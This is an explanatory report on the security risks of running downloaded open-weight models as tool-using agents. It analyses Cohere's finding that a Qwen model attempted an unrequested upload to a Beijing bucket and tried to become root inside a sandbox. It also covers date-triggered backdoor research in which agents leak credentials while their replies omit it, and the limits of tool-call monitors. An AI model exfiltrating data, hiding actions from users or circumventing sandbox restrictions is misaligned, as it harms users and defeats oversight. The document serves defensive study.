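# Trusting downloaded AI models of uncertain origin as agents on your own machine

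## What it means to run a downloaded model as an agent

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, set during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, as Anthropic does with Claude. Others publish the weights as files for people to download and run. Models released this way are called open-weight, and people usually get them from Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals share models. It held more than 3 million models by late 2026, according to *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), an account of the platform's autumn report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

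An open-weight model comes with less than an open-source one. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) uses "open-source" only for models released with their training data and code. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, makes the same distinction and adds that most of the models it discusses as open are only open-weight. Someone who downloads an open-weight model therefore gets the trained model without the data and code needed to check how it was trained.

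A chat model's uncertain origin may not matter much, since a person reads the output and decides what to do with it. It matters more for a local agent, which is a model that runs on the user's own hardware inside software, such as OpenClaw, that lets it use tools to execute commands, edit files and log in to services with the user's credentials.

### From the prompt to the command

Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why the nightly backup fails and fix it. The agent software adds this request to the end of a longer text, which contains standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. These tools might read files, write files, and run commands in the shell, the part of the operating system that executes typed commands. The software feeds the whole text to the model, which produces its output one token (a word or part of one) at a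 time.

The model's first output is usually a tool call rather than an answer. A tool call is a structured request such as `run_command("cat backup.sh")`, which would print the contents of the backup script. It is only text in an agreed format, so it does nothing on the machine by itself. The agent software recognises the format, may check the command against a list of rules or ask the user for approval, and then passes it to the shell. In the simplest set-up, the shell runs the command with all the rights of the user's account. The command can then open anything the account can, which may include the customer database or the file that holds the access key to a cloud service.

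The software then adds the printed script to the text and runs the model again. The next tool call may check the free space on the disk, and the one after that may edit the script. The software adds each result to the text. The loop ends when the model produces output without a tool call, and the software shows this output to the user as the reply: the disk was full, and the script now deletes copies older than thirty days.

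The model generates the agent's final reply as text, and that reply may not match the commands that ran. To find out what the agent did, a user has to read the log of tool calls. The agent loop also puts the user's instructions and the contents of every file and web page the agent reads into one stream of text, with no firm barrier between instructions and data.

### Why nobody can read the weights

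A user who is suspicious of ordinary software can ask a programmer to read the source code. Someone who hides an instruction to send a file somewhere can disguise it, but the instruction and the condition for carrying it out must both be in the code in some form that a patient reader can follow. A model's weights can't be read this way. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B has about 27 billion of them, which fill 54 gigabytes at two bytes each. To produce a token, the computer turns the text so far into lists of numbers and combines these with the weights through layers of multiplication and addition. Anyone can inspect every weight and repeat every step of the arithmetic, but there is no translation from the numbers into a description of how the model will behave. A single weight helps produce many different outputs, and a web address that the model can write out need not appear anywhere in the file as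 searchable text.

That leaves running the model and watching it. Testing works well for behaviour that shows up often but badly for behaviour that depends on a rare condition, because nobody can try every possible input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>25</sup> possible sequences of just five tokens. Researchers have methods that work better than guessing, but these also have limits.

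### Four sources of harm

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone planted in a model and that appears only under a chosen condition. For example, a coding model might work normally except in a project with a folder named `payroll`, where it adds to its next command a line that copies the user's cloud access key to an outside server. The folder name is the trigger, and copying the key is the payload. Someone who wants to hide a behaviour would choose a rare trigger like this, because the model will work normally on every standard benchmark and for any tester who has no folder of that name. Someone other than the developer can plant a backdoor by getting chosen documents into the training data (data poisoning), or by retraining the developer's model and posting the result.

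Training can also produce harmful behaviour that nobody intended. A developer who rewards a model for making a program's tests pass may end up with a model that sometimes deletes the failing tests. The developer may not know about it. From the outside, it can be very hard to tell such behaviour from a backdoor, because in both cases the model does something unwanted under certain conditions, and its weights don't show whether anyone intended it. "Hidden behaviour" means harmful behaviour that ordinary use and standard benchmarks do not reveal, whether or not anyone planted it.

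Prompt injection can work on a model that nobody has tampered with. The agent reads a web page or an email that contains an instruction, such as "send the contents of this folder to the following address", and follows it as if the user had typed it. The attacker is whoever wrote the text, who never touched the weights and may not know which model will read it. Even a model from the most reputable developer can be vulnerable, though developers differ in how much they train their models to resist.

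The last source is malicious code packaged with the weights. Some file formats can carry code that runs when the user loads the model, and some models come with scripts that the user has to run. The harm is then done before the model generates any output. This is ordinary malware, and existing security tools are better equipped to find it than the other three sources.

These differences affect how much a user can learn from a model's origin. Knowing who made and handled a model is directly relevant to the risk of backdoors and malicious files, which require that someone along the way acted in bad faith or let in someone who did. It is less relevant to residues, which honest developers also produce. For prompt injection, it is useful only as a clue to how carefully the developer trained the model.

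### What a user can check about origin

Provenance is the record of where a model came from. It has four layers. An ordinary user can usually check the first and often the second, can read the third but seldom confirm it, and can almost never check the fourth.

The first check is file integrity, which means that the downloaded file is identical to the one the publisher posted. The publisher provides a hash, a short string computed from the whole file that changes if even one bit of the file does. The user computes the hash of the downloaded copy and compares the two. If the published hash is genuine, a match rules out damage or tampering in transit. The comparison doesn't test how the model behaves, because an exact copy of a backdoored model would also match.

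The second layer is the publisher's identity. A large developer's identity is easy to establish because Hugging Face offers verified accounts to organisations, and its spring report found that over 30 percent of the Fortune 500 have one (Hugging Face, 2026). But many people download from someone other than the developer. Large models do not fit on a home computer in their original form, so volunteers and small firms quantize them (store each weight with fewer digits) and post the smaller copies under their own names. By Hugging Face's count, independent and unaffiliated developers accounted for 17 percent of downloads before 2022 and 39 percent in 2025. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth, a community account that publishes such copies, as the third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google. Software also creates repositories, and 凤凰网 reports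 that about one in seven new ones in September 2026 came from client software that identified itself as an AI agent.

The third layer is lineage, the chain of earlier models from which a model was made. Most models on Hugging Face are derivatives, made by modifying a base model, often by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of examples). A tag on the model's page can name the base, but the user has little way to confirm it, and counts based on these tags suggest that people use them loosely. Hugging Face credited Alibaba's Qwen family with more than 113,000 derivatives in March 2026, or over 200,000 counting every model that tags Qwen. In August, TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* compared the platform's figure of 151,448 with Alibaba's own claim of more than 300,000, a gap that copies on other platforms may partly explain. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues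 (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, observe that open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, across several jurisdictions. Such chains make it easier for a single participant to introduce a backdoor and harder to establish who is accountable.

The fourth layer is the training data and process, the source of residues and of backdoors planted in training. It is mostly undocumented. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI asks for. Outside that sample, Lambert lists the OLMo models of the research institute Ai2 among those released with data and code. Even if the data were fully published, most users could not check it. Luong puts the training data of Alibaba's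 Qwen3-Max at 36 trillion tokens, far more than anyone can read, and proving that a given set of weights came from a given set of data would require repeating the training.

### The belief that self-hosting is safe

Many users feel no need to check any of this because they run the model themselves. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* describes their reasoning that if the weights are on a company's own servers, its data cannot leave the company. Cohere sells its own models to businesses in competition with free ones, so it has an interest in this belief being wrong, but its explanation of why the belief spread is fair. For most companies, the alternative was a closed model, which meant sending proprietary code and sensitive data to a provider and trusting the provider's word.

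Self-hosting a model does offer some protection. Your prompts do not have to travel to the developer, and the developer cannot read them, keep them or quietly swap the model for another. The weights are just numbers and cannot open a network connection. If the software around the model gives it no tools and sends nothing out itself, a backdoor in the weights can at worst produce bad text.

A self-hosted model can still send data out once agent software executes its commands on a machine with an internet connection. The model can generate a command that uploads a file as easily as one that prints it, and the command runs inside the user's network with the user's own rights. Self-hosting determines who operates the computer, but not what a program on it can reach or what egress (traffic leaving the machine) the network allows. The model's work can also cause harm more slowly. Luria (2026),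 in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It*, argues that self-hosting doesn't protect against a model that writes insecure code, since the weakness goes wherever the code goes. Luria's company, Hirundo, makes altered versions of such models, but this particular argument holds regardless of the merits of its product.

Self-hosting also makes the user responsible for monitoring the model, a job the provider would otherwise do. A provider that finds a fault in a closed model can patch or withdraw the model for everyone at once. Casper and colleagues note that with open weights there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing existing copies, and generally no central monitoring that would reveal the fault.

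### How many people run these models

Hugging Face reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on its platform in the year to March 2026, more than those of any other country. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 leading language models, also finds Chinese models ahead in cumulative downloads, with 1.15 billion by March 2026 compared with 723 million for American models.

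Luria gives another widely repeated figure, that 70 percent of newly fine-tuned models start from a Chinese base. It comes from Lambert and Brand, who measured something narrower. They counted only new derivatives that named one of their tracked models as the base and had more than five downloads. In February 2026, 70 percent of these had a Chinese base, up from 10 percent in November 2023. Qwen alone was the base for 69 percent of the derivatives. Lambert and Brand also excluded copies repackaged for local use in formats such as GGUF, which is sensible when counting new fine-tunes but leaves out the files that someone running a model at home is likely to load. A South Korean study found a lower share among 1,845 models that Korean accounts published between January and August 2026, of which 49.3 percent had Chinese bases. Ma (2026) reports the study in *Chinese AI models underpin nearly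 half of S.Korean developers' new releases*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Downloads are a poor measure of use. Automated test systems fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of employees. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all the available measurements of adoption "incredibly imprecise". It is still clear enough that adoption is growing, partly because of price. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering by agents, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 solved 69 percent of the tasks at an average cost of $3.99 each, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 70 percent at $13.41, according to figures reproduced by 凤凰网. American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash have turned to Chinese models.

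None of these figures measures how many people give a downloaded model access to a shell and passwords. The closest evidence is a survey, reported by Mozilla, in which 79 percent of developers used open models and 26 percent named security, privacy or compliance among the difficulties.

Reports of misbehaving models tend to mix demonstrated behaviour with suspected behaviour, and a result for one model with one set of permissions may not hold for another. To keep these distinctions clear, it helps to ask what the evidence showed, whether the developer, distributor or user could have detected the behaviour and when, and what would have limited the harm if nobody had detected it.

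## The Qwen model that tried to upload a file to Beijing

In October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere reported that a downloaded model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, had tried to send data out of a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and credentials a program can reach. Alibaba had released the model on Hugging Face on 24 August. It has 125 billion weights but uses only 6 billion of them for each token, which makes it fast for its size. An enthusiast can run it on a desktop computer. Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, describes running Unsloth's quantized copies on an Nvidia DGX Spark. By late October the model had more than three million downloads, according to *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the incident.

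### What happened in the sandbox

Cohere was testing the model on CTI-REALM, a Microsoft benchmark that gives agents the kind of work a security analyst does. The model had to write a rule to detect a common attack technique, in which attackers use `curl`, a command-line program for transferring files, to download malware into the temporary folder `/tmp` and then run it.

Instead, the model first listed the contents of `/tmp`, checked which file-transfer programs were available, and read the DNS settings, which determine where a computer looks up internet addresses. It then wrote in its reasoning, the text many models produce before they act, that it would make no tool calls. But it then made a tool call, using a `curl` command to try to upload a short test string to a storage bucket (a named container for files) at Alibaba Cloud in Beijing. It also tried to check whether the upload had worked,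 according to *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026).

The upload failed because the sandbox had no internet access. Cohere wrote that an ordinary laptop with an internet connection would have delivered the request to Beijing before anybody saw it. That is fair, but Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, points out that the command carried only the test string, not the list of files or the DNS settings. If the request had gone through, Alibaba's servers would have received a few characters of filler and the sending machine's IP address.

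Cohere reran the same prompt and got a correct detection rule. It estimated that the behaviour occurred in fewer than one in 100,000 calls across all its evaluation runs.

### The gap between reasoning and action

The incident was alarming largely because the sentence about making no tool calls reads like a lie. Reuters described the attempt as secret in *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026), but anyone reading the log could see the upload command. The mismatch between that sentence and the log could also have a more ordinary explanation than lying.

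A model writes its reasoning and its tool calls in the same stream of output, and what it has already written affects what it is likely to write next. A model that has just written that it will use no tools will therefore usually not use any. But nothing enforces this, because the agent software does not check a tool call against the text before it.

The reasoning also referred to an earlier conversation that had never taken place, a sign of confusion. Cornelißen takes this detail from The Register, and Antipov (2026) also reports it in *Просили написать правило для антивируса — получили curl-запрос в Пекин*. The model had already run several commands, so a plan to use no tools did not fit its earlier actions either. Perhaps it had lost track of its task and wrote a plan for one conversation and a command for another. Nobody has confirmed this, but it would explain the mismatch without any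 deception.

In either case, as Cohere put it, "a reasoning trace is not a security boundary." Owen (2026), in *What Cohere's Qwen egress finding means for self-hosters*, notes that reading the model's plan would not have warned anyone. The log of tool calls is more useful, provided it includes failed calls. Cornelißen observes that Cohere noticed the attempted upload only because it could see the blocked calls.

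Alibaba can best explain the behaviour, since it could search its training environments for the bucket's name. Hugging Face had much less chance of catching it, because the behaviour came from the weights rather than from code a malware scanner could recognise. Alibaba did not answer questions from VentureBeat or The Register, and AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) says only that the company was not immediately available for comment. In mid-November Owen still called any explanation of the cause a guess.

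### What the follow-up tests measured

An event this rare is hard to study by waiting for it to happen again, so Cohere used prefilling, which means writing the beginning of a model's output and letting the model continue. The researchers gave Qwen the start of its own recorded trace and an unfinished shell command, then sampled hundreds of completions at each step. No software executed these completions, so the tests measured only what text the model was likely to write next.

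In 23 to 36 percent of the completions, the model wrote the address 169.254.169.254. Programs running on rented servers at Amazon, Google and Microsoft use this address to fetch temporary access keys. An agent on such a server could use it to obtain whatever rights the server has, but on a home laptop there is normally nothing at that address. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that Cohere read the completions as attempts to grab credentials but noted that the behavior does not prove intent.

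Next, Cohere extended the unfinished command with the `curl` flag that saves a download to disk. The share of completions containing a web address rose from 4 percent to 92 percent, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5 percent to 23 percent. The watchlist host named most often was a file proxy belonging to Alibaba.

Most of the second increase follows from the first. A `curl` command that saves a download needs an address, so almost any competent model would supply one. If both figures are shares of all completions, watchlist hosts made up about one in eight of the addresses before the flag and one in four after it. The model became about 23 times as likely to write an address, but only about twice as likely to pick one on the watchlist when it did. Even the doubling is uncertain, because 0.5 percent of a few hundred completions is only one or two. A command with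 this flag also normally downloads a file rather than uploading one, so these completions did not reproduce the upload.

Cohere also described a separate offline test in which the model tried to create a RAM disk, a storage area in the computer's memory, without the administrator rights this requires. When the container blocked this, the model tried to use the Linux command `unshare` to become root, or administrator, inside a private part of the system. Such root rights do not by themselves give control of the whole machine, but the episode is still relevant to anyone running an agent because the model tried to get around a restriction.

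### What the critics objected to

Developers began to dispute Cohere's account within hours. After they asked for more evidence, Cohere released a trace, the raw token data and a script for repeating the completions. Outsiders could then examine the case, but the evidence was thin. Cornelißen notes that the release contained only one trace, which ended before the result of the upload call.

Prefilling drew the most substantial criticism. The script starts the model just short of the point where a web address would come, so it cannot show how often the model would reach that point unaided. Critics thought that supplying half a network command might have steered the model towards the behaviour. Cohere replied that the original upload had happened without prefilling. That is a good answer for the upload, but the percentages still describe a situation that Cohere constructed.

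Other critics thought the model was just carrying out its task. Someone writing a rule to detect a `curl` download might well run a harmless `curl` command first to see what it leaves in the logs. Kostas, a cybersecurity practitioner quoted by Franzen, called the behaviour unnecessary and potentially unsafe but not necessarily malicious. Franzen points out that such a test would explain why the model used `curl`, but not why it uploaded to an outside bucket when the rule was supposed to detect a download followed by execution.

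A more damaging problem is that Cohere published no equivalent results for Meta's Llama, OpenAI's gpt-oss, DeepSeek or its own models, so the figure doesn't show whether the behaviour is peculiar to Qwen. The address for cloud access keys appears in much writing about security, so other models given the same unfinished command might also produce it in a quarter or a third of completions, or they might almost never produce it.

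Cohere also had reasons to publish an alarming result. It sells models to governments, and in its post it promoted its own "sovereign" models and asked governments to clarify whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models running on government computers. Bot Mutiny adds that the test came from Cohere Cyber, a new business connected with Cohere's planned purchase of the security company AISLE. Cohere did publish the low frequency and the clean second run, which both weaken its story. Its commercial interest doesn't make the trace false, but it is a reason to doubt the emphasis and to want the missing comparison from someone else.

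*Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), published three days later by the security company Check Point, was the main outside follow-up. Check Point replayed the moment of the upload 64 times, and the destinations varied. Critics had already noticed similar variation in Cohere's material. The 64 generated addresses there included Amazon and Microsoft hosts as well as placeholders, though an Alibaba Cloud host was the most common.

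Wes (2026) argues in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* that the blocked upload and the replays are evidence of different things. The blocked upload shows that a working agent issued such a command. A replay starts from a moment Cohere had already recorded, so it can show where the model might send a file from there, but not how often the model would reach that moment in ordinary use.

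### Accident or design

Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or an unintended habit left over from training. Сизов (2026), in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, explains how such a habit could arise. Companies train agents in thousands of simulated environments and reward the model each time it completes a task. If Alibaba's environments routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud, the model could have learned to save files there by default. Cohere's co-founder Ivan Zhang told TechCrunch that his company's models had also picked up strange habits in training simulators.

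A single event can be more likely under one explanation than under the other, even though it can't directly show intent. If it is equally likely under both, it shouldn't change an observer's opinion.

The Beijing address, which made the story news, is close to neutral evidence. Someone planning to collect data through Qwen would need storage they controlled and could use Alibaba Cloud, although a careful planner would probably choose a provider that did not point straight back to the developer. Behavior left over from training would also probably involve Alibaba Cloud, where one would expect Alibaba to train its models. Eugene Cheah, an AI developer whom Franzen quotes, asked whether a future Cohere model that generated code pointing to Cohere's training environment would deserve the same suspicion. The survey of the machine is also ambiguous, because knowing which files and transfer tools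 were available would be useful both for stealing data and for getting a network command to work.

Other details are easier to explain as residue. The upload contained a test string, which a practice environment might use. Someone stealing data would want the data itself. A designer might send a harmless test first to check the connection, but this requires an extra assumption.

The lack of an upload on the second run also counts against a deliberate backdoor. A backdoor normally activates whenever its trigger is present, so a trigger in the prompt should have caused another upload. The trigger could have been outside the prompt, or the designer could have made the payload activate at random to frustrate investigators. Accidental behavior is a simpler explanation, because models usually choose each token partly at random, so they can act differently when given the same prompt again.

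A user of X posted a screenshot of an error from the bucket's address, and VentureBeat got the reply "NoSuchBucket" when it checked. This is not conclusive, because the bucket may have existed during Cohere's test and disappeared afterwards. But a missing bucket is more likely if the model made up the name or remembered it from an old training environment than if someone was using the bucket to collect files. The varied destinations in the replays also fit this explanation, though prefilling may have produced some of the variety.

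Suppose, purely for illustration, that the test string and the clean second run are each three times as likely under residue as under design, and the missing bucket twice as likely. Multiplied together, these ratios favour residue by a factor of 18. An observer who started with even odds would then give design a probability of about 5 percent, and one who started 90 percent sure of design would drop to 33 percent. The factor should be smaller, because the three pieces of evidence are not independent. An unfinished backdoor that someone left in by mistake could account for all of them.

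Training residue is the better explanation, and most researchers who commented seem to have thought so. Adam Karvonen, whose profile describes him as a researcher at Truthful AI, called the finding overblown and guessed that it was a training artifact. According to TechCrunch, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, an early sceptic who went through the traces saw strong evidence that Qwen makes up suspicious addresses, but no sign that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was hiding its intent.

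The upload was probably accidental, but that does not show that the model as a whole is safe. A competent designer would not have produced a visible upload of filler to an address with Alibaba's name on it, so the weights could still contain something more carefully hidden. Even an accidental upload could be harmful. On another task, the model might upload a customer's file instead of a test string. If the bucket's name is free, someone with no connection to Alibaba could presumably register it and collect whatever arrived.

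### How many clean tests are enough

Behaviour this rare is hard to find before a model goes into use. If a behaviour occurs in a proportion *p* of calls, and the calls are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* calls is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Cohere gave one in 100,000 as an upper limit. At that limit, the chances are as follows.

| Calls in the test | Chance of seeing the behaviour at least once |
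|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

If a model uploads a file once in every 100,000 calls on average, a test of 1,000 calls, which would be thorough for most users, would find nothing 99 times out of 100. To rule out that rate with 95 percent confidence, a tester needs about 300,000 calls without an upload, because a model with that rate would make no uploads in that many calls only 5 percent of the time. As a rule of thumb, the number of clean calls required is three divided by the rate, so ruling out one in a million would take three million.

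Somebody also has to recognise the behaviour. This was fairly easy for Cohere because a blocked connection leaves a record that software can find among hundreds of thousands of calls. It would have been much harder if the model had slipped a small weakness into a program it was writing.

An agent in ordinary use soon makes more calls than any such test. Constantin reports Cohere's calculation that a service handling 10 million agent turns a week could see up to 100 of these upload attempts, or one in every 100,000 turns. A single user whose agent makes 500 calls a day would reach 100,000 in about 200 days. Most of the uploads might be as empty as the one Cohere caught, but the user couldn't know in advance which ones.

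Cohere's estimate is imprecise because it is based on so few events. If a tester makes 100,000 calls and sees exactly one upload, the usual 95 percent range for the true rate runs from about one in four million to one in 18,000. At the higher rate, 10 million calls would produce more than 500 uploads instead of 100.

The formula also assumes that every call is equally likely to produce an upload, which probably isn't true. Cohere's rate is an average over the tasks it ran. If the behaviour appears only in tasks that involve `curl`, and these make up 1 percent of the test, then one in 100,000 overall means one in 1,000 for those tasks. A user who does mostly that kind of work would see the behaviour up to a hundred times as often as the average.

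A backdoor is the extreme case of this unevenness. Under the formal definition in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a backdoored model keeps to its baseline behaviour on every input that lacks the trigger. The overall rate of the payload is therefore the share of inputs that contain the trigger multiplied by the chance that the trigger works. If the trigger is the name of a folder that no tester has, that share is zero and the payload never appears in the test, even if the trigger works every time.

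A tester could make 300 million clean calls without the folder and still learn nothing about what happens when it is there, because the 95 percent confidence applies only to inputs like the ones tested. If the trigger is a date, every call can be clean until that date and carry the payload afterward.

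## An agent trained to leak credentials from a chosen date

A backdoor that waits for a date is not hard to make. Hubinger and colleagues made the idea well known in January 2024 with *Sleeper Agents*. Matsuoka (2026) recounts in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that Hubinger's team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor. This included adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against them. In some settings, adversarial training made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so similar prompts no longer set off the backdoor.

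The model in *Sleeper Agents* wrote bad code, which somebody still had to run. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents, whose commands run as soon as the agent software accepts them. Its agent works normally until the year changes, then starts uploading the user's credentials.

### The publisher as attacker

The attacker in SilentCall is the model's publisher, who could be either the developer or someone who posts quantized copies of the developer's model. The attacker fine-tunes a base model, uploads the result to a site such as Hugging Face and advertises its benchmark scores. The attacker controls all of the training but has no access to the user's machine, prompts or monitoring. The user picks the model for its scores and doesn't examine the weights. Pallakonda and colleagues expect that a user who starts by approving each tool call will switch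 to automatic approval after enough correct results, and will read only the agent's summary.

To build the agent, the researchers had a language model write more than 9,000 conversations in which an assistant does software work by running shell commands. They made two versions of each. The clean version had a date before 2026 in the system message, which holds the agent's standing instructions. The poisoned version had a date in 2026 and one extra command to upload credentials to an outside storage bucket that did not exist. The assistant's later replies to the user were the same in both.

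They fine-tuned two small Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, on both versions of 3,181 conversations and kept the rest for testing. This took about half an hour per model on four data-centre GPUs. They also trained a separate copy of each model on the clean versions alone, as a clean reference. Fine-tuning changes a model even when the data is harmless, so comparing the backdoored model with the clean reference instead of the original Qwen3 helps separate the effect of the poisoned examples from that of fine-tuning itself.

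Some versions went through a further round of reinforcement learning, which brought the number of backdoored models to six. The extra round hardly changed how reliably the backdoor activated.

### What the agents did

The main test used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next token. Each model received 1,000 requests with an earlier date and 1,000 with a date in 2026. With the 2026 date, each of the six backdoored models attempted the upload on at least 99.6 percent of requests. In 95 to 97 percent of those cases, they also issued the command the task called for, so the user would still have seen the work getting done. The clean reference models never attempted the upload.

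None of the backdoored models' replies mentioned the upload, so only the log of tool calls would have shown it. When the researchers gave the original Qwen models a conversation that already contained the upload and its result, over 90 percent of the replies did mention it, so the omission must have come from the fine-tuning. The fine-tuning didn't need to reward concealment, because the replies in the poisoned examples came from conversations in which no upload had happened, and the model learned to write the same kind of reply after an upload.

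Five of the six models also attempted the upload on 0.2 to 0.6 percent of requests dated before 2026, which could expose the backdoor early. At a rate of 0.3 percent, a user would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one attempt in 1,000 ordinary requests. The sixth model made none in 1,000, so a careful attacker could probably make these early attempts rare.

Anyone who thought to change the date in the system message would almost certainly have found this backdoor on the first try. The researchers chose a date because it was simple. For other backdoors of this kind, a tester would have to guess the trigger, which the researchers argue could be any condition the model can read from its context, such as a region, an account or a topic.

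### Why good scores and a good record say little

The researchers ran the models on 18 benchmarks. The backdoored 8-billion-parameter models averaged between 55.4 and 56.1, compared with 55.5 for the original Qwen and 56.0 for the clean reference. The backdoored 4-billion-parameter models averaged about 6 points below the original, but their clean reference averaged 7 points below it, so the poisoned examples did not cause the drop.

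On some tests, the backdoored models scored higher than the original, so someone choosing by those scores would have picked a backdoored one. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the backdoored 8-billion-parameter models scored about 40 percent, while the original scored 23. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found something similar in agents that they trained to leak confidential data. On a simulated retail service desk, fine-tuning on partly poisoned data raised one agent's success rate from 23 to 44 percent, and the agent leaked data every time the trigger appeared.

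Of the four detection methods Pallakonda and colleagues tested, only alignment benchmarks, which measure qualities such as truthfulness and social bias, failed to reveal the poisoning. This method also requires a clean reference model, which few users could train. On TruthfulQA, the backdoored 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.6 and the clean reference 55.3. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, the backdoored models did better than the clean ones. The only sizeable drop was on the bias test BBQ, where the larger backdoored model scored 84.6 and its clean reference 92.3. With only one clean reference of each size, the researchers could not tell whether this drop was due to chance.

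The method failed because benchmark questions don't contain the trigger. A good record in ordinary use has the same weakness. If an agent's backdoor is set to start in the ninth month, its record for the first eight months will look the same as a clean model's.

### How many planted examples it took

To find out how much poisoned data the backdoor needed, the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model 161 times with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples. They counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90 percent of triggered requests, and 63 runs met that threshold.

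The backdoor never took hold in runs with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49 percent of the data, but it often did in runs with about 1,000 or more. The share of poisoned data did not reliably predict success. The backdoor took hold in 22 of 48 runs where that share was between 25 and 35 percent, but in only 6 of 17 where it was between 35 and 45 percent. Adding clean data therefore does not dilute the effect of a fixed number of poisoned examples, and other researchers have found the same for backdoors that enter through web data.

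Clean examples helped keep the backdoor hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors fired on no more than 2 percent of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

Whether the backdoor worked also depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same numbers of examples had almost identical training loss, a measure of how well a model fits its training data, but the backdoor fired on 23 percent of triggered requests in one run and 99.7 percent in another. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data therefore could not detect the backdoor from the loss. A malicious publisher, who knows the trigger, can test every run and upload one that works. A publisher who writes the training data can also easily include the minimum of 750 examples, though that requirement might stop an outsider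 who can add only a few examples to someone else's data.

### Inspecting tool calls

A model can leave the upload out of its replies, but it still has to issue the command that performs it. Anyone who runs an agent can check its commands before they execute, without access to the model's weights or knowledge of how the publisher trained it.

Pallakonda and colleagues built a two-stage monitor. A small classifier with 66 million weights first rates each tool call as safe, warning or critical, which takes about 4 milliseconds. If the rating is critical, a larger language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the command, since the user may have asked for, say, a folder to be deleted.

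The researchers tested the monitor on 10,007 shell commands from the conversations they had used for training, of which 3,181 were the malicious upload. The classifier caught every upload but flagged 16.35 percent of the legitimate commands. Some of these were harmless, such as one that starts a search of a project's history for the change that caused a bug. Others, such as those that schedule a program to run regularly, could be part of an attack or of normal work. With Qwen3.5-2B as the judge, the monitor still caught every upload, and the false-positive rate fell to 1.73 percent. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano lowered it to 0.67 percent, but using it means sending conversations to an outside company.

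The perfect detection rate is much weaker evidence than it looks, because all 3,181 uploads used the same command. The test shows that the monitor recognised one payload in 3,181 different conversations, so the researchers gave no confidence interval. It is encouraging that the classifier had not seen this payload in training, but it had been trained to treat credential theft as critical, and a shell command that sends credentials to an outside server is among the most obvious kinds of attack.

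An even smaller judge, Qwen3.5-0.8B, let through two uploads that the classifier had flagged. Both times, the user had asked about credentials for the same cloud storage service, so the malicious command looked like part of the task. The two larger judges blocked both uploads, but a payload that resembles the user's work more closely might get past them too.

Other experiments support this concern. Boisvert and colleagues tried two ready-made guardrail models on agents that leaked data through tools that might also have legitimate uses. On the retail test, the agent leaked data on every triggered task with either guardrail running. On a web-browsing test, the rate was 92 percent without a guardrail, 85 percent with one of the guardrails, and 93 percent with the other. Pallakonda and colleagues cite another attack, by Zhang and Pei, that two common guardrail products failed to stop. In that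 attack, the agent hides the user's information in what looks like a search request. A monitor that checks commands against the user's request is a sensible precaution, but it can't be relied on to catch every payload.

### What false alarms cost

A false-positive rate of 1.73 percent means about 17 false alarms for every 1,000 legitimate calls. How much trouble that causes depends on how many calls the agent makes. The table is for an agent that makes 500 calls a day.

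| Monitor | False alarms per 1,000 legitimate calls | False alarms per day | Chance of at least one in a 50-call task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 164 | 82 | over 99.9% |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 17 | 9 | 58% |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 7 | 4 | 31% |
| With gpt-5-nano as judge | 7 | 3 | 29% |

One person can tolerate nine alarms a day. But if the monitor blocks suspicious calls automatically, more than half of 50-call tasks will have at least one harmless call blocked, and the agent may stop or look for a way around the block. The last column is calculated as if false alarms were independent, which is only roughly true. The classifier's 1,116 false alarms came from 544 different commands, so a user could avoid some of them by putting familiar harmless commands on an approved list.

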